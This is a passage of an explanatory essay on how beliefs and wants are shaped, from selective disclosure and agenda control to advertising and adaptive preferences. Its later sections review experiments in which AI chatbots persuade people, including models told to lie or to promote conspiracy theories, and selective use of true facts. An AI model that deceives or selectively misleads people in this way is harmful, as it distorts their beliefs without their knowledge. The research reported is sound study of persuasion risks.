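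An A is evidence for red, but how strong it is depends on how many balls the sender had to choose from. If senders always show their best ball, the correct beliefs are:

| Balls drawn | Chance of having an A to show, red urn | Same, yellow urn | Correct belief in red after seeing an A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 60% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 99.5% | 50% |

With fifty balls to choose from, almost every sender can produce an A, so seeing one is very weak evidence. A receiver who neglects selection treats it as a random draw and concludes every time that the urn is red with 82 per cent probability. Over many urns her average belief would be about 82 per cent, although only half of them are red, so her posteriors no longer average to the prior. The prosecutor could only spread the judge's beliefs around an average of 0.3, but a sender facing someone who neglects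 selection can shift the average.

The students were somewhere in between. Receivers became more sceptical as the number of balls grew, but their guesses were too high in every version of the experiment. They made errors of similar size about balls that senders had concealed and balls they had selected. Selection distorted their guesses more overall because it was much more common. Senders disclosed only about two thirds of what they could when they had no spare balls, but 95 per cent or more when they had 10 or 50 to choose from. A rule that forced them to fill their quota would therefore have changed very little.

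A minority of senders held back their best balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they did not want to deceive anyone. Having more balls to choose from can also make the selected evidence more informative. If the sender must show three balls out of ten draws, a red urn yields at least three As about 90 per cent of the time, and a yellow one only 7 per cent. Seeing three As is then strong evidence that the urn is red, and seeing fewer is strong evidence that it is yellow.

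Scientists can select evidence too. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports that, in an experiment where one player could influence the sample another used to judge a result, the first player always benefited from that influence. In the lobbying example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a group facing a rational politician does best to commission either a fully revealing study or none. Industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry, so perhaps their audience is not fully rational, or the industry cannot commit to leaving the results alone.

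Every ball in the experiment was real, and every message would have passed a fact-check. A speaker can therefore steer someone's belief using only accurate statements. To tell whether this has happened, one has to ask what else the speaker could have said and how they chose what to say, then compare the listener's belief with the one the listener would have formed from all the evidence or a fair sample of it. An employer with fifty true stories about union drives can almost always find a discouraging one, and an AI system that can produce hundreds of facts has even more to choose from. Whether selecting true statements in this way is manipulative is a separate question.

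Choosing what someone learns can also benefit them. In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) studied firms and campaigns that use personal data to decide what to tell each person. Both sides can benefit, presumably because people hear more about what matters to them. The outcome depends on the level of competition, whether people are wary of the data collection, and whether firms can also personalise prices.

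### Heresthetic

An agent can also win a decision without changing what anyone believes or wants. In the 1980s the political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of structuring a decision so that one's own side wins, such as by choosing the order of votes or adding an alternative that splits the opposition.

Suppose a council has three equal factions and enough money for one project:

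- The first prefers a road to a school, and a school to a tax cut.
- The second prefers a school to a tax cut, and a tax cut to a road.
- The third prefers a tax cut to a road, and a road to a school.

In a vote between two options, the road beats the school, the school beats the tax cut, and the tax cut beats the road. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third will win. The chair can therefore get any result by choosing which option to leave until last, even if every councillor knows all the facts and keeps the same preferences.

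As with selective evidence, the targets can defend themselves if they see what is happening. If the tax cut will be voted on last, the first faction can vote for the school in the opening round, although it prefers the road. The school then beats the road and goes on to beat the tax cut, which that faction likes least.

Heresthetic is a kind of agenda control, the second of Lukes's dimensions of power. It differs from preference-shaping because it changes the options and the procedure. The distinction is less clear when a politician wins by raising a new issue. If the issue divides opponents who already disagreed about it, this is heresthetic. If people come to care about the issue only because the politician keeps raising it, their wants have also changed.

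## Changing what someone wants

Repeatedly raising an issue is only one way to change what people want. Because accurate information would not undo a change in wants, researchers could test for one by giving people all the relevant facts and seeing whether they still make the same choices. Few studies do this, so much of the evidence on how wants change is partly evidence about beliefs.

### Repetition and pairing

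People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. The psychologist Robert Zajonc named this the "mere exposure effect" in 1968, because it needs no reward and no new information. In a typical experiment, people see unfamiliar drawings or nonsense words different numbers of times and then rate how much they like each one. One common explanation is that familiar things are easier to perceive, and people mistake this ease for liking. Another is that people are slightly wary of anything new and relax when nothing bad happens.

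Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis put the average correlation between exposure and liking at 0.26. This is equivalent to a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations, enough to move a typical rating from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. A later analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking rises and then falls as exposures accumulate for things people see, but it found no such curve for sounds. The effect is also larger when people see many different items in the same presentation, which neither explanation predicts. Most of these experiments use things nobody had any reason to care about, such as nonsense words, so the results may not apply to how people feel about a job or a government.

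People can also come to like something more when it appears alongside something they already like, as when an advertisement shows a soft drink at a happy party. Psychologists call this evaluative conditioning. *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) pooled 214 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, almost the same as for mere exposure.

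The effect was stronger when people noticed the pairing, and the evidence that it works on people who don't notice is thin. When researchers repeated a well-known experiment with 1,478 adults, they found a small effect among participants who counted as unaware under the original definition, but none under three other definitions. The question is still open, because one common way of measuring awareness makes it harder to detect an effect in people who didn't notice. People who do notice may also conclude something from the pairing, such as that people similar to them enjoy the drink, in which case it has changed a belief as well as a liking.

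### Habit and the brands people grew up with

A habit can control what people do without changing what they want. Someone who repeats an act often enough in the same setting will start doing it whenever they are there. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they said they disliked the stale kind. In a meeting room, where they had no such habit, they ate less of it.

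Past consumption can also leave lasting preferences. In the United States, a brand that dominates one state may trail its rival in another. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, used these differences to study people who had moved between states, looking at the two leading brands in each of 238 types of packaged goods. Migrants face the same prices, shelves and advertisements as their new neighbours, so they would buy the same things if the past did not matter. About 60 per cent of the gap in brand purchases between the old state and the new one closed as soon as people moved, but the rest took more than twenty years to halve.

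Suppose a coffee brand has 70 per cent of the market in the state people leave and 30 per cent in the state they move to. New arrivals would buy it about 46 per cent of the time, and twenty years later they would still buy it about 38 per cent of the time. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that preferences formed by past experience explain 40 per cent of the geographic variation in market shares.

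This is some of the best evidence that wants can change, because it separates the effect of people's history from the effect of their current options. It does not show which part of their history mattered. It could have been drinking the coffee, watching their parents drink it or seeing twenty years of its advertisements. Some may also be wrong about the local brand because they have never tried it, although that seems less likely after twenty years.

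### A new politics textbook

Schools can reach a whole generation at once. Between 2004 and 2010, China's government introduced a new high-school politics curriculum with the open aim of shaping students' views. Provinces switched in different years, and each entering class used either the old textbooks or the new ones throughout high school. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. They compared students who entered high school before and after their province switched, using provinces that did not switch in those years to account for nationwide trends.

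Students who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more, saw China as more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets and unconstrained democracy. These shifts were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The median persuasion rate was 8 per cent, meaning that 8 of every 100 students who would not otherwise have held a view the government wanted came to hold it. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not rise, so the textbooks had not simply made students more trusting.

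The textbooks had no significant effect on national identity, and support for protecting the environment fell slightly, although the government had wanted to strengthen both. Students invested less in stocks and bonds, in line with their scepticism about markets, but their political activity did not detectably change.

Students may have given safe answers, although they answered privately and many were willing to rate officials poorly. Only 18.6 per cent of invited students took part. Cantoni and colleagues later surveyed 347 students who had not taken part, and the estimated effects went in the same direction as in the first survey on 8 of 12 measures.

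It is also unclear how much the textbooks changed what their readers wanted. Trust in officials is mostly a belief about how officials behave. The word "election" appeared 120 times in the new textbooks and twice in the old ones, and readers of the new ones knew more about Chinese elections. Attitudes to markets and democracy are closer to wants, but they too depend on what people expect markets and democracy to do. The study is strong evidence that a government can change what educated people think, even when they know its motives and can read other views online, but weaker evidence that it can change what they value.

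### How much advertising sells

Advertisers constantly use repetition and pairing, so the laboratory effects might be expected to show up in shops. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) looked for them in the sales of 288 established American brands from 2010 to 2014, using weekly data from 12,671 stores. Firms advertise most where and when they already expect to sell, which makes advertising look more effective than it is. The researchers therefore controlled for differences between stores, seasons and months. Much of the remaining variation in advertising was close to accidental, because firms buy most airtime long in advance and can't always get a slot in a particular place and week. Comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a television market's border gave nearly the same results.

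They measured the effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1 per cent. The median was 0.014 and the mean 0.023, and two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the median, a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1 per cent more. More than 80 per cent of the brands lost money on an average week's advertising. Earlier reviews of published studies reported average elasticities above 0.15, perhaps partly because journals prefer to publish large effects.

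These results are compatible with the laboratory ones. A few exposures can noticeably change how people rate an unfamiliar drawing, but most shoppers have decades of experience with cola. The results also don't show that advertising never creates wants, because the brands were already well known and the findings may not apply to new products. Shapiro and colleagues counted only the effects of the previous year's advertising, so a brand's popularity could still be due to earlier advertising even if another week of ads adds almost nothing.

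### Do producers create the wants they satisfy?

The usual case for producing more is that it satisfies people's wants. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that this is a poor reason to produce if production also creates those wants, through advertising and envy. Envy works without any help from advertisers, since, as he wrote there, "One man's consumption becomes his neighbor's wish".

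Galbraith imagined demons that give a man a passion every morning for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. If the demons came uninvited, it would make sense to get him what he craved. But if he had cultivated them himself, and satisfying the passion only stirred them up, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons". Galbraith objected to crediting production with meeting a need that production had caused. Econlib quotes him as accepting that there is a good case for satisfying wants even when their origins are frivolous or immoral.

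Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that almost all wants come from other people. The innate ones are probably only food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately teach children to like literature, but this does not make literature worthless. Hayek also thought the claim that "production creates the wants" was ambiguous. Producers as a group are part of the environment that forms people's tastes, but they compete with one another, and no single producer can determine what a consumer will want. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a single producer could do so.

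Hayek is right that a want's origin does not settle its importance. But he doesn't address whether the new want leaves the person better off, which is where his literature example differs from Galbraith's demons. Suppose a person's contentment is 10 on some scale. An advertisement makes them ashamed of their shirts, which lowers it to 7, and a new shirt brings it back to 10. The shirt is worth 3 to them when they buy it, yet the advertisement and the shirt together have gained them nothing. If learning to enjoy novels instead raises their contentment from 10 to 14, they are better off, even though someone else created that want too. Galbraith's argument therefore applies to the shirt but not to the novels. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the person's life with what it would have been without the new want, which is hard when their standards have changed along with their tastes.

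The television results support Hayek's claim that one producer has limited control over what people want. They are weaker evidence about producers as a group. If advertising for one cola made people want cola in general, it should also help rival colas. Shapiro and colleagues found that the effect of the leading competitor's advertising varied widely between brands but centred on zero. That is a little evidence against Galbraith, though a slow cultural shift towards wanting more of everything would hardly show up in week-to-week changes.

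### Explaining new tastes with stable ones

In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists should stop explaining behaviour by changes in taste. They assumed that basic tastes are stable and much the same for everyone. On their account, people change in how well they can turn goods into the things they basically want. For example, someone who listens to a lot of music becomes better at appreciating it, so they get more from each further hour and listen more.

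Becker and Kevin Murphy applied the idea to addiction in 1988. In simplified form, a person's satisfaction depends on how much of something they consume now (c) and on a stock of past consumption (S), part of which fades each year:

satisfaction = u(c, S), where next year's S = (1 − d) × S + c

Here d is the fraction of the stock that fades. Suppose a concert is worth 1 + 0.5 × S to someone and a ticket costs 3. If they have never been to a concert, it is worth only 1 to them, so they stay at home. If a friend takes them to five concerts, the next is worth 3.5, ignoring fading, so they buy a ticket. They seem to have acquired a taste for concerts, but the formula 1 + 0.5 × S has not changed. Addiction works similarly, except that the growing stock also makes the person worse off overall.

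In 1993, Becker and Murphy treated advertisements as goods that people consume together with the product. Seeing athletes wear a pair of shoes may make the shoes more enjoyable to own, much as butter makes bread more enjoyable to eat. The advertisement raises demand without changing the person's tastes, which already favored the combination.

One can redescribe almost any change of want in this way by adding to the list of things that satisfaction depends on, so the models are informative only when they make further predictions. The 1988 theory predicts that people who expect cigarettes to cost more next year will smoke less now, to avoid building up a habit they will have to pay for. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found this pattern in American cigarette sales. But Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst later showed that the standard test, when applied to aggregate data, also makes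 milk, eggs and oranges look addictive.

Other evidence could better distinguish the accounts. If a brand appeals to people because of false beliefs, it should not appeal to well-informed people. Bronnenberg, Dubé, Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2015 that pharmacists buying headache remedies chose national brands over store brands only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the average shopper. Much of the demand for those brands therefore seems to come from beliefs that an expert would reject. Either changed tastes or a stock of past consumption could explain the migrants' attachment to old brands. Researchers could tell these apart by testing whether people who know they will soon move avoid becoming attached to a local brand, as the forward-looking consumer in Becker and Murphy's theory would.

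The dispute between Galbraith and Hayek needs a different test. A government could ban all advertising for one type of product in a few regions, and researchers could measure sales and contentment there. If people bought less and were no less content, Galbraith would have a good case about that product. If they bought just as much, advertising would not have been creating the want. If they bought less and were less content, the want would probably have been worth having.

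### The fox and the grapes

Wants can also shrink to fit what is available. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster took the title of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) from this story and called the result an *adaptive preference*. Wanting something one can't have is uncomfortable, and a person can relieve the discomfort by ceasing to want it, without noticing that this is what they are doing. (Strictly, the fox has changed a belief about the grapes. A fox with an adaptive preference would decide that he had never much cared for grapes.)

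Elster contrasted this with deliberate *character planning*. A Stoic or a Buddhist may also end up wanting only what they can have, but they have chosen to become that sort of person. The two can look identical from the outside, though Elster added that people who plan their character tend to learn to value what they have, whereas the fox belittles what he lacks.

Learning can also look much the same. Someone who has always lived in the country may say they prefer it to the city, then move to the city and come to prefer that. If they would prefer the country again after moving back, their preference is following their options, but if they would still prefer the city, they have probably learned something by living there. This comparison is hard to make in practice because few people move back and forth.

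Psychologists have looked for a related effect in the laboratory. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods, let each of them choose between two, and asked for new ratings. They rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, as if giving it up had made it less attractive. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this would happen even if tastes never changed. Ratings are imprecise, and a woman who gives a toaster and a radio the same score but picks the toaster probably liked it slightly better all along, which her next rating is likely to reflect. Later studies that corrected for the problem still found a shift, but a smaller one.

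The economist Amartya Sen gives a more troubling example from a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Sen took this as a sign that the widows had come to expect very little. They may instead have thought it pointless or improper to complain, as James Scott would have suspected, and it is hard to tell which from a survey. Even if Sen was right, the widows may still have wanted more than they expected.

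Critics object that the label disrespects people who choose sensibly among bad options. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes women in a conservative Muslim community in Delhi who live in seclusion and veil in public. Many of them find this restrictive, but it also gives them standing in the community, and they would lose a great deal by defying it. An outsider who says that their wants have adapted treats them as dupes, when they may understand their position better than the outsider does. Similarly, when disabled people say that their lives are good, others often assume that they have merely lowered their standards.

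In the model's terms, these critics point out that narrow options can produce the same choice as shrunken wants. A woman may wear a veil because the penalty for going without one is high, while wanting exactly what she would want elsewhere. This is a strong objection to inferring adaptive preferences from people's behaviour, but it does not show that wants never adapt. Some of the Andhra Pradesh women whom Nussbaum described came to reject traditions they had once valued. It seems best to ask people what they would choose if they had more options, and to call a want adaptive only if there is evidence about how they came to have it. Even then, a person may have good reason to keep a want that began as an adaptation.

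### When a score replaces a goal

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one way that people's wants change *value capture*. Someone whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and comes to base their decisions on that version instead. Unlike a vague goal such as being healthy, a number is clear, is easy to compare with other people's, and shows progress every day.

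Suppose someone buys a step counter to get healthier. To them, health includes strength, sleep and enjoying the outdoors, but the device counts only steps. At first they use the count as a rough guide. After a few months they skip their swim because it adds no steps, and pace around the kitchen at eleven at night to reach 10,000.

Choosing steps over a swim can have causes other than value capture. If an employer pays the person for each step, the cause is inducement. If they wrongly think that steps are better for them than swimming, the cause is a mistaken belief, which a doctor could correct. It is value capture if they learn that the swim would do them more good and still prefer the steps, because reaching the step count has become what they want.

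Experiments give the idea some indirect support. Jordan Etkin (2016) found that people who could see a measure of their activity, such as how far they had walked, often did more of it but enjoyed it less, and were less likely to continue once the measuring stopped. These results don't show that people came to value the number for itself. If they had, one might expect them to enjoy reaching it.

Scores can also help people get what they already wanted. Someone who never exercised may become healthier by chasing 10,000 steps, and may happily ignore the counter when they are ill. Nguyen mainly worries about people who can no longer ignore it. A company chose steps because a cheap sensor can count them, and it applied that one measure to millions of customers with different bodies and ideas of a good life. The measure can change what those customers want even if nobody at the company intended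 it to.

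## Changing beliefs in conversation with AI

A chatbot can respond when someone disagrees with it, unlike a textbook or television advertisement, which gives everyone the same message. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. In the past few years, researchers have told these models to argue for one side of a question and measured how much people's opinions changed.

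### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly pick some of them to talk with a model that has instructions to argue for the statement. The others, the control group, have no conversation or chat about something neutral.
3. Everyone rates the statement again.
4. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

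If the first group ends at 62 and the control group at 53, the effect is 9 points. The control group provides a baseline, which researchers in Gary and Appalachia had to guess.

An average effect of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by 9 or that one person in ten moved by 90. It also doesn't show whether beliefs or wants have changed.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used a similar method on people who believed in conspiracy theories, a group with a reputation for ignoring evidence. Talking with a model weakened their belief for at least two months.

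### How far opinions move

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how persuasive 19 AI models were on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. For two of the models, conversations were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

Opinions about famous politicians are harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect at 2 to 3 points in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. It was larger among people who had opposed the candidate the model supported. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards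 Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris model.

Scientific American reports that Lin's team found larger effects among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The largest effect was among 500 people in Massachusetts, whose opinions on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved by more than 10 points after they discussed it. Many of these voters had probably thought little about psychedelics, whereas Americans had been hearing about Harris and Trump for years.

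It is still unclear whether a conversation with AI persuades people more than a good advertisement does. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising usually shifts votes by less than one percentage point, so even the American result looks large by comparison. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment that compared the two directly, which is fairer than comparing separate studies. Some participants watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, and others talked with a chatbot about the same policy. Across three policies, the chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisements.

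### Against debaters and canvassers

The evidence that AI can out-argue people is stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, in a study first released as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* and supported by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants discussed British policies with either a model or a human, without being told which.

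| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using a coaching tool | 9.7 |
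| AI models | Instructions to argue with facts | About 13 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual human's estimated effect was as high as the models' average.

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance, but they tied with a model that the researchers had restricted to human speed and message length.

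A further experiment tested whether the models could also change what people do, comparing them with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. People who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Most of this difference came from larger donations, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

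Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than signing up for a monthly donation. The experiments also took place in text, between strangers, and the humans could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. Canvassers used to face-to-face conversation may do better in person, as may a friend or doctor the listener already trusts.

### More facts, more persuasion

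AI models were usually more persuasive than the debaters, and the speed and length of their replies may explain why. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held a model to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, became about 4 points less persuasive, and tied with the debaters.

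The number of claims also accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of humans and models. Once the researchers adjusted for it, they found no clear difference between humans and AI.

The earlier British study found something similar. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave their models one of eight strategies. Telling a model to present plenty of facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that political campaigners use did worse than that simple instruction: framing the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. On average, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in the effect. Lin's team tested this by stopping a model from using facts, and its effect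 fell by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

Model size mattered less than one might expect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently of equal size, differed by 3.5 points because of their *post-training*, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from its initial text.

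The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive by training a second model on past conversations to predict which reply would change a person's views most. At each turn, the original model wrote at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a fairly persuasive system. The method added much less to models that their developers had already trained extensively.

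Restricting the speed and length of the AI's replies provides good evidence that facts are important, but it also made people wait longer, enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood. However, their ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell nearly twice as far, which supports the explanation based on facts. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

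It is less clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it. They would then be ignoring how the claims were selected, as people did in the urn experiment, since a model told to argue one side could probably have produced an equally long list for the other.

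### Whether the facts have to be true

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues rated 81 per cent of the claims in these experiments as more accurate than not, using an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. But the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at first, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

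The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims may appear because a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of good ones. In the study of debaters and canvassers, people's judgments of whether their partner had lied were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

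Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether it is easier to argue for the truth. In their four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with a model that argued either for it or against it. An automated check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. There was no control group, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked about something else. The average changes in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

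| Model and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, allowed to lie | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o, allowed to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to lie | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to lie | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4, allowed to lie | +20.9 | −18.5 |

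The truth had no consistent advantage when models were free to lie, though it did produce more big changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for one. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. Even with them in place, it tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations.

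Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds and left its ability to debunk them almost intact. In 15 per cent of conversations, it did not promote the theory and often argued against it. Even when it did promote the theory, it was only 64 per cent as effective as it was without the instruction.

In contrast, making things up did not help a model argue about policy. Most policy questions have true and relevant facts on both sides, so a model can argue either side without lying. Far fewer such facts support the claim that the government controls people with aircraft trails. If that is why the results differ, an instruction to be accurate will protect people best when the evidence is lopsided, and will do little to stop a model from arguing one side of an ordinary political dispute.

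Even then the protection is incomplete, because GPT-4o could still raise belief through selective disclosure, emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

A model's training can also prevent it from promoting conspiracy theories. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same permission to lie as Claude, Gemini and Grok, but it mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

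### Corrections and what people share

After the conversations that promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have misled them, and a second model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. The conversations had probably changed beliefs rather than wants, since accurate information reversed the change. When the researchers also checked the claims of models that had argued against a theory, participants remained as sceptical as before, which suggests that they were not simply agreeing with whichever model they heard last.

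These corrections came within minutes, from the people who had arranged the deception. Outside an experiment, someone misled by a chatbot may never hear a correction, or may hear it months later from a source they don't trust.

The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social-media post about their theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After a model argued for the theory, the share who would post in support rose by at most 9 points, and the rise was not statistically significant for any model. But across the four models, beliefs had moved about as far toward the theory as away from it, excluding conversations in which a model did not follow its instructions.

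People may be more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately believe, since spreading a false story can damage their reputation. That caution would slow the spread of false beliefs. But nobody actually posted anything, and people may be less cautious on a real platform where their friends already share the theory.

### Tailoring, arguing back and trust

Experiments so far give little support to the common worry that AI will persuade people by using personal data to tailor its arguments. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that written messages from GPT-4 were no more persuasive when the model had data about the reader. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain either. The much larger British study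 found a gain from personal data, but it averaged only 0.4 points and did not exceed 1 point for any method.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) is an exception. In its short online debates, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had basic facts about the person it was debating, but not detectably more persuasive without them. The study was far smaller than the British one, so the British estimate is probably the better guide.

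These results concern information that a model has before a conversation starts. In the British study, models without the extra data could still adapt to what the person said. This adaptation may partly explain why conversations persuaded more than written messages. The extra data were also fairly limited, mainly demographic details, political views and a short explanation of the person's opinion. A chatbot that has talked with someone every day for a year has much more information about them.

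People may also resist less when they are talking with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking with a chatbot and others with a person, but a model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. They seem to have thought that a chatbot's position was fixed, so there was no point in trying to change it.

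The label caused this effect, because it was the only thing that differed. But it can't explain most of the other results. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, participants did not know for certain whether their partner was AI. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that belief fell whether or not people recognised that they were talking to an AI. The label may matter more for questions like when to exercise, where people have weaker opinions and fewer facts to discuss.

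Long, instant replies might also leave people too little time to think of objections, whoever they believe is writing. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade quickly, so if this explanation is right, the effects of AI should fade faster than those of human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found no sign of faster fading.

Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while those who used it often were harder to persuade. These findings were correlational, but *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people had been led to see it as politically biased. Trust may therefore determine whether people take a model's facts seriously, which would make it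 a condition for the main explanation rather than a rival to it.

### How long the effects last

The effects on people's political opinions fade. After a month, about 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained in the British study, and about a third of the effect remained in the American one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants for their opinions again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the people from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

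The change in conspiracy beliefs that Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 lasted better than changes in political opinions. Perhaps this is because people seldom hear more about a particular conspiracy theory, whereas news and friends keep moving their political opinions back to where they were.

Some of the immediate effect may come from participants giving higher ratings to please the researchers, without changing their minds. Participants can often guess what researchers hope to find, and in Lin's experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. This can't be the whole explanation, because people are unlikely to still be trying to please the researchers ten months later, and those who donated after talking to the AI gave up real money. But it could partly explain why the effect dropped so far from 12.9 points.

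The participants were also people who sign up for paid surveys. Those in the contest with debaters and canvassers typically spent 14 minutes discussing policy. In the earlier British study, people could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee but stayed for about seven, so they presumably found the conversation interesting. They might not have started it without payment, though, and people who avoid such studies might respond differently.

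Reach can matter more than persuasiveness. If one adult in twenty had a conversation that moved their opinion by 12.9 points, average opinion across the population would move by about 0.6 points. If only 1.9 of those 12.9 points remained months later, the shift in the average would be about 0.1 points. An opposing campaign with its own chatbot could cancel even that. But people may talk with the same chatbot hundreds of times a year, and these experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

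## Influence through everyday AI tools and feeds

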